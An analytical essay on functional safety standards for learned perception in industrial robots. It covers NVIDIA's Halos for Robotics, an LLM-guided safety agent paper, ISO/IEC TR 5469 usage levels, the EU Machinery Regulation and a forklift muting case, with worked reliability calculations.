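In October 2025, a safety practitioner wrote on a mailing list, under the heading *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, that engineers might one day have to defend not having used AI that would have prevented an accident. In the same message, the practitioner asked AI developers for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that their concept is valid, and complained that some people cheer as soon as a system behaves well.

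This is a strong case for adding learned perception to the safety channel. Switching off or shrinking the conventional protection in exchange is a separate step, because the machine then depends on the network to detect people the conventional sensor would have detected.

### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026, extending its safety system for cars to industrial robots, humanoids and mobile robots. The hardware is IGX Thor, a computer module for large neural networks. It includes a "Functional Safety Island", a small processor with its own inputs and outputs, power and clocks. This removes two of the shared parts discussed in the section on independence, although the island is still on the same module as the AI. A separate bridge connects sensors and motors to the module over Ethernet.

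The safety software, Halos Core, comes in two configurations. One combines Linux for ordinary applications with small real-time systems on the safety processors. The other adds a hypervisor that keeps the AI in a Linux domain and the safety functions in a separate domain under QNX, a real-time operating system long used in certified products.

Neither of these parts needs a learned model. The AI enters the safety channel through the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, open-source software that uses cameras mounted around a worksite:

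1. A perception system based on AI tracks people and vehicles across the cameras and reports events, such as a person entering a marked area.
2. A monitor looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those in the training data.
3. An integrator combines the reports from several cameras. It forwards those that reach a high confidence threshold and discards those that arrive late.
4. A program with fixed rules runs on the Safety Island. It can stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily mute the robot's own safety functions.

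NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory accredited by the US body ANAB. Its staff check whether a manufacturer has integrated the Halos parts correctly and issue an inspection certificate. The manufacturer takes the certificate to an outside certifier, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides whether to certify the finished system. This can save repeated work, but the outside certifier's review should not be a formality, because NVIDIA is inspecting products built on its own technology.

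At launch, the parts had reached different stages:

| Part | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Functional Safety Island | "SIL 3 capable" |
| Halos Core | Certified to automotive safety standards; robotics configurations in early access |
| Robotics middleware | Available, but not yet for safety applications |
| Automated trailer loading with external cameras | TÜV Rheinland had inspected the safety concept |
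| Person detection on Agility's humanoid, Digit | Inspection by NVIDIA's laboratory, to be followed by outside certification |

"SIL 3 capable" means that a designer can use the processor in a SIL 3 function if the rest of the function also qualifies. Suppose the fixed rules fail dangerously once in 100 million hours, but the cameras miss one person in 10,000 and someone enters the area twice an hour. The function then misses a person about every 5,000 hours, and a more reliable processor would hardly change that. NVIDIA's launch announcement gives no miss rate for its person detection.

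### The LLM-guided safety agent

In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a camera-based safety channel that they call deterministic. The channel has two learned parts. At design time, a large language model interprets ISO 13849-1 and extracts the quantities for a stop rule, which engineers are then supposed to verify. While the robot runs, a small neural network finds people in the camera images.

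The rest is conventional code. It converts each person's position in the image into a distance d from the robot and checks the rule

d ≥ v(max) × T(stop) + 1.5 × d(brake)

Here v(max) is the highest relative speed between the person and the robot, T(stop) is the delay from the camera to the decision, and d(brake) is the robot's braking distance. If the person is too close, the robot makes a category 1 stop. Two boards of the same type do this in parallel and monitor each other.

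| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Delay from camera to decision | 35 to 40 ms on average, 58 ms at most |
| Time to detect a hung neural processor | 2 ms |
| Time to detect a drop in supply voltage | 38 ms |
| Time to detect a sensor fault | 2.0 s |
| Recognition of unusual objects | AUC 0.68 |
| Recognition of unusual behaviour | AUC 0.75 |

The delays come from 10,000 cycles in three scenes, which cannot rule out a longer delay. But a late result triggers an emergency stop, so lateness mainly reduces output. The two seconds for a sensor fault were chosen to avoid false alarms. A person can walk 3.2 metres in that time, so the other board has to provide the protection meanwhile.

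AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen abnormal example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. On one of the six datasets the AUC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. These two functions ran on a workstation, and Huang and colleagues present them only as a feasibility study.

The paper does not report how often the network misses a person, although the whole channel depends on detecting people. "Deterministic" describes the rule and its time limit, but the rule has no distance to check if the network misses someone. The second board would probably miss the same person if it runs the same network on a similar image.

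The rule itself also has a gap. It allows for the person's movement during the 58 milliseconds before the decision, but not properly for their movement while the robot brakes. For the robot in the earlier worked example, which moves at 1 metre per second and needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, the rule requires

2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.38 m

With the same reaction time, the formula for the protective separation distance requires 1.08 metres. The person walks 0.48 metres during braking alone, so the arm would hit them. The error may arise partly because ISO 13849-1 covers the reliability of control systems, while the separation formula is in ISO 10218-2. An engineer's review should catch such an error, but if it doesn't, both boards will reliably carry out the wrong rule.

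Huang and colleagues describe their work as a practical path towards Category 3 and PL d and do not claim certification. Their tests support that description much better for the hardware than for the detection of people.

### Usage levels and classes in TR 5469

Under TR 5469, the evidence a use of AI needs depends on the AI's role and on how mature the methods for assessing it are.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
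|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions | A camera network decides whether the arm stops |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network checks the scanner for dirt |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that decides automatically | A language model drafts the stop rule |
| B2 | Development tool for a function that does not | A language model drafts a diagnostic display |
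| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A route planner keeps the robot away from people, so it has to stop less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A VLA moves a fixed arm that a scanner and safety PLC can stop |

Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough alone but are sufficient when combined with additional methods. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods, so TR 5469 provides no way to use Class III technology at levels A1 to C. At level D any class is acceptable, even a model that keeps learning during operation.

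The original argument for two channels amounts to a claim that the primary channel is at level D. With many of the camera-based filters described earlier, level C would be a more accurate rating for the primary channel, because a worse AI makes unsafe proposals more often, so the filter can miss more of them.

The line between levels C and D is easy to misjudge. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed an AI system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship is refuelling. Operators can use the forecast to act early, and a conventional emergency shutdown triggers when the concentration becomes flammable. Flehmig and colleagues put the AI at level D because a fault in it cannot prevent the shutdown. But its purpose is to make shutdowns rarer, and ISO/IEC's examples of level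 C include changing how often a safety system has to act. The shutdown seems well protected under either classification, but level C would rule out Class III models and learning during operation.

KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a critique from the German accident insurers' research institute, criticizes the draft for basing its classes on whether a technology complies with functional safety standards, even though the report exists because those standards do not deal with AI. Neither the features of the technology nor the risk of the application affects the classification. The published version kept this approach. An unchanged network could therefore move from Class III to Class II when someone publishes a better test method.

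TR 5469 allows the monitor to use AI if the developer can justify its independence from the primary system. One of its examples is a smaller network trained on the main model's outputs and labelled data to predict how far those outputs can be trusted. Such a network may be useful, but it could easily learn the main model's mistakes.

### Standards still in progress

TR 5469 gives guidance, and Nemko, a testing and certification company, notes that nobody can obtain certification against it alone. ISO and IEC are turning it into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says this is needed because gaps in the existing standards make it difficult for industries to adopt AI. The German project entry for the first part, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, lists AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions around an AI system,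 and AI as a development tool. The committee evidently intends to regulate learned safety functions rather than exclude them.

The specification is not finished. Voting on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft and found no standard on the subject. NVIDIA says it is the convenor for this specification and for IEC 61508. Companies often lead such work because they have the experts, but NVIDIA also sells a product that the requirements will affect.

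For industrial robots, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 provides no separate method for assessing learned safety functions, which must reach the same PL or SIL as any others. For the small, slow robots in Class I, the required level is PL b or SIL 1, below the level at which IEC 61508 begins to advise against AI. These robots may therefore be the easiest place to introduce learned safety functions, although PL b still limits dangerous failures to one in 100,000 hours.

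Robots that balance make it harder to keep AI out of the safety channel. A humanoid's safe state may be standing still, and many humanoids balance with a learned controller. In that case, the controller performs part of the safety function, unless the designers add a conventional backup such as the one in the pendulum example. Robots that balance also need their own standard, ISO 25785-1, which was still in development when NVIDIA launched Halos.

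ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, follows the Simplex principle. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function need full assurance, but the complex function they supervise does not. This makes it easier to use AI in the primary channel, but a learned monitor would still need full assurance.

China is leading work on an international standard for AI in vehicles, with joint project leaders from China and the United States, as 王 reported in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026). Li Bo, a researcher at the Chinese automotive standards institute, gives a limit of one failure in 10,000 operating hours for automated driving, which the standard would divide among the AI subsystems. That is the highest rate in the range for PL a, the lowest performance level, although not every failure is necessarily dangerous. Developers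 can test such a modest target, since 30,000 hours without a failure would support it with 95% confidence.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, permits learned safety components under stricter supervision. Before sale, an independent notified body has to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. If such a system is built into a machine and not sold separately, the notified body has to assess that system.

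Makers of many other machines may assess conformity themselves, as may makers of some high-risk machines if they follow harmonised standards. Self-assessment is not available for learned safety components. A robot does not fall into this category merely because it contains AI, provided its VLA only performs the task and a conventional safety PLC supervises it. The regulation therefore gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep the last safety layer conventional.

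It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that no longer changes after training. A manufacturer could argue that such a network does not evolve, but the regulation's reasons for outside assessment, such as opacity and dependence on data, still apply to it, so a cautious manufacturer would plan for the assessment.

The regulation also prohibits a self-evolving control system from taking a machine beyond its defined task and movement space. A conventional safety function that monitors position can enforce the limits on movement. The limits on the task are harder to enforce, for the reasons given in the discussion of decision safety.

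### AI that can only tighten the limits

In a compromise between the two camps, a conventional layer sets the limits, and a learned component may tighten but never loosen them. The rule for speed limits in the section on independence works this way. So do the AI's suggestions in the separation theorem, which can only shrink the set of permitted actions.

If the AI can only tighten limits, the channel misses a person only when both parts do:

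P(miss) ≤ P(conventional layer misses)

If the AI can also relax them, one mistake by the AI is enough:

P(miss) ≤ P(conventional layer misses) + P(AI wrongly relaxes the limit)

Suppose the conventional layer misses one person in a million and stops the robot needlessly ten times per shift. The AI misses one person in a thousand, adds two false alarms per shift, and recognises nine of those ten stops as unnecessary.

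| | Missed people | Needless stops per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional layer alone | 1 in a million | 10 |
| AI may only tighten | At most 1 in a million | Up to 12 |
| AI may only relax | Up to about 1 in a thousand | 1 |

The compromise keeps the conventional layer's guarantee, but it does not solve the problem that leads companies to want AI in the safety channel. It can even add needless stops. It is most useful against hazards that the conventional layer cannot detect, such as a person on the workbench or a dangerous product in the gripper. Like the stricter-limits rule, it works only where the stricter action is safer.

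A design can also break the rule without muting anything. In the first worked example, an arm with a slow sensor needed a protective field of 1.71 metres. Suppose its designer installs a camera network that usually slows the arm earlier. The designer therefore reduces the scanner's field to 1.19 metres. While the robot runs, the AI only tightens the limits, but the arm is no longer safe without it. A simple check is to remove the AI on paper and calculate whether the machine still meets its required PL.

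### The forklift in the trailer

NVIDIA's trailer-loading system fails that check. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the Safety Island mutes the forklift's onboard safety system. The Safety Island reactivates that system if a worker enters the area or the monitor detects that the cameras' view has deteriorated. While the onboard system is muted, protection depends on the AI correctly detecting whether anyone is in the area.

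Muting is an old technique. A light curtain in front of a packaging machine has to ignore the pallets that pass through it, and conventional sensors trigger the muting. ISO 13849-1 requires that muting not reduce the safety that the protected function needs. If the forklift's own protection has to reach PL d, the system that mutes it should be equally dependable. The camera network is at level A1 in the terms of TR 5469.

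With two entries an hour during muting, a limit of one missed entry in a million hours allows the cameras to miss one person in two million. Testers would need about six million independent entries without a miss to support this rate. A missed worker can be injured only if they also come near the forklift, and a full risk assessment could count that as a reduction in risk. But the reduction would have to be justified by the layout of the site, not by confidence in the network.

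The monitor closes only part of the gap. It can detect dim light or steam on a lens, but it may not flag an image of a worker half hidden by a stack of pallets in good light, because the image itself can look ordinary.

The integrator's settings also matter. A high confidence threshold makes sense for the message "the area is clear", but for "a person may have entered" it suppresses the doubtful sightings that should end the muting. Discarding late reports is safe only if the lack of fresh reports also reactivates the forklift's sensors, just as a broken wire stops a machine that uses de-energise-to-trip. NVIDIA lets developers adjust this logic, so each installation would need its own check.

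A loading dock could instead use a conventional light curtain to guard the only entrance to the trailer. Before loading begins, a worker would press a button outside to confirm that nobody is inside. Breaking the curtain would end the muting of the forklift's sensors, unless position sensors confirmed that the forklift itself was passing through. The AI could still watch the area through cameras and end the muting early, so it could only make the forklift more cautious. The forklift would keep most of its speed.

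This works because a trailer has one entrance. In an open warehouse aisle, people can come from several directions, so a light curtain cannot enclose the robot's path. The operator then has to accept a slower robot or show that the cameras miss people rarely enough.
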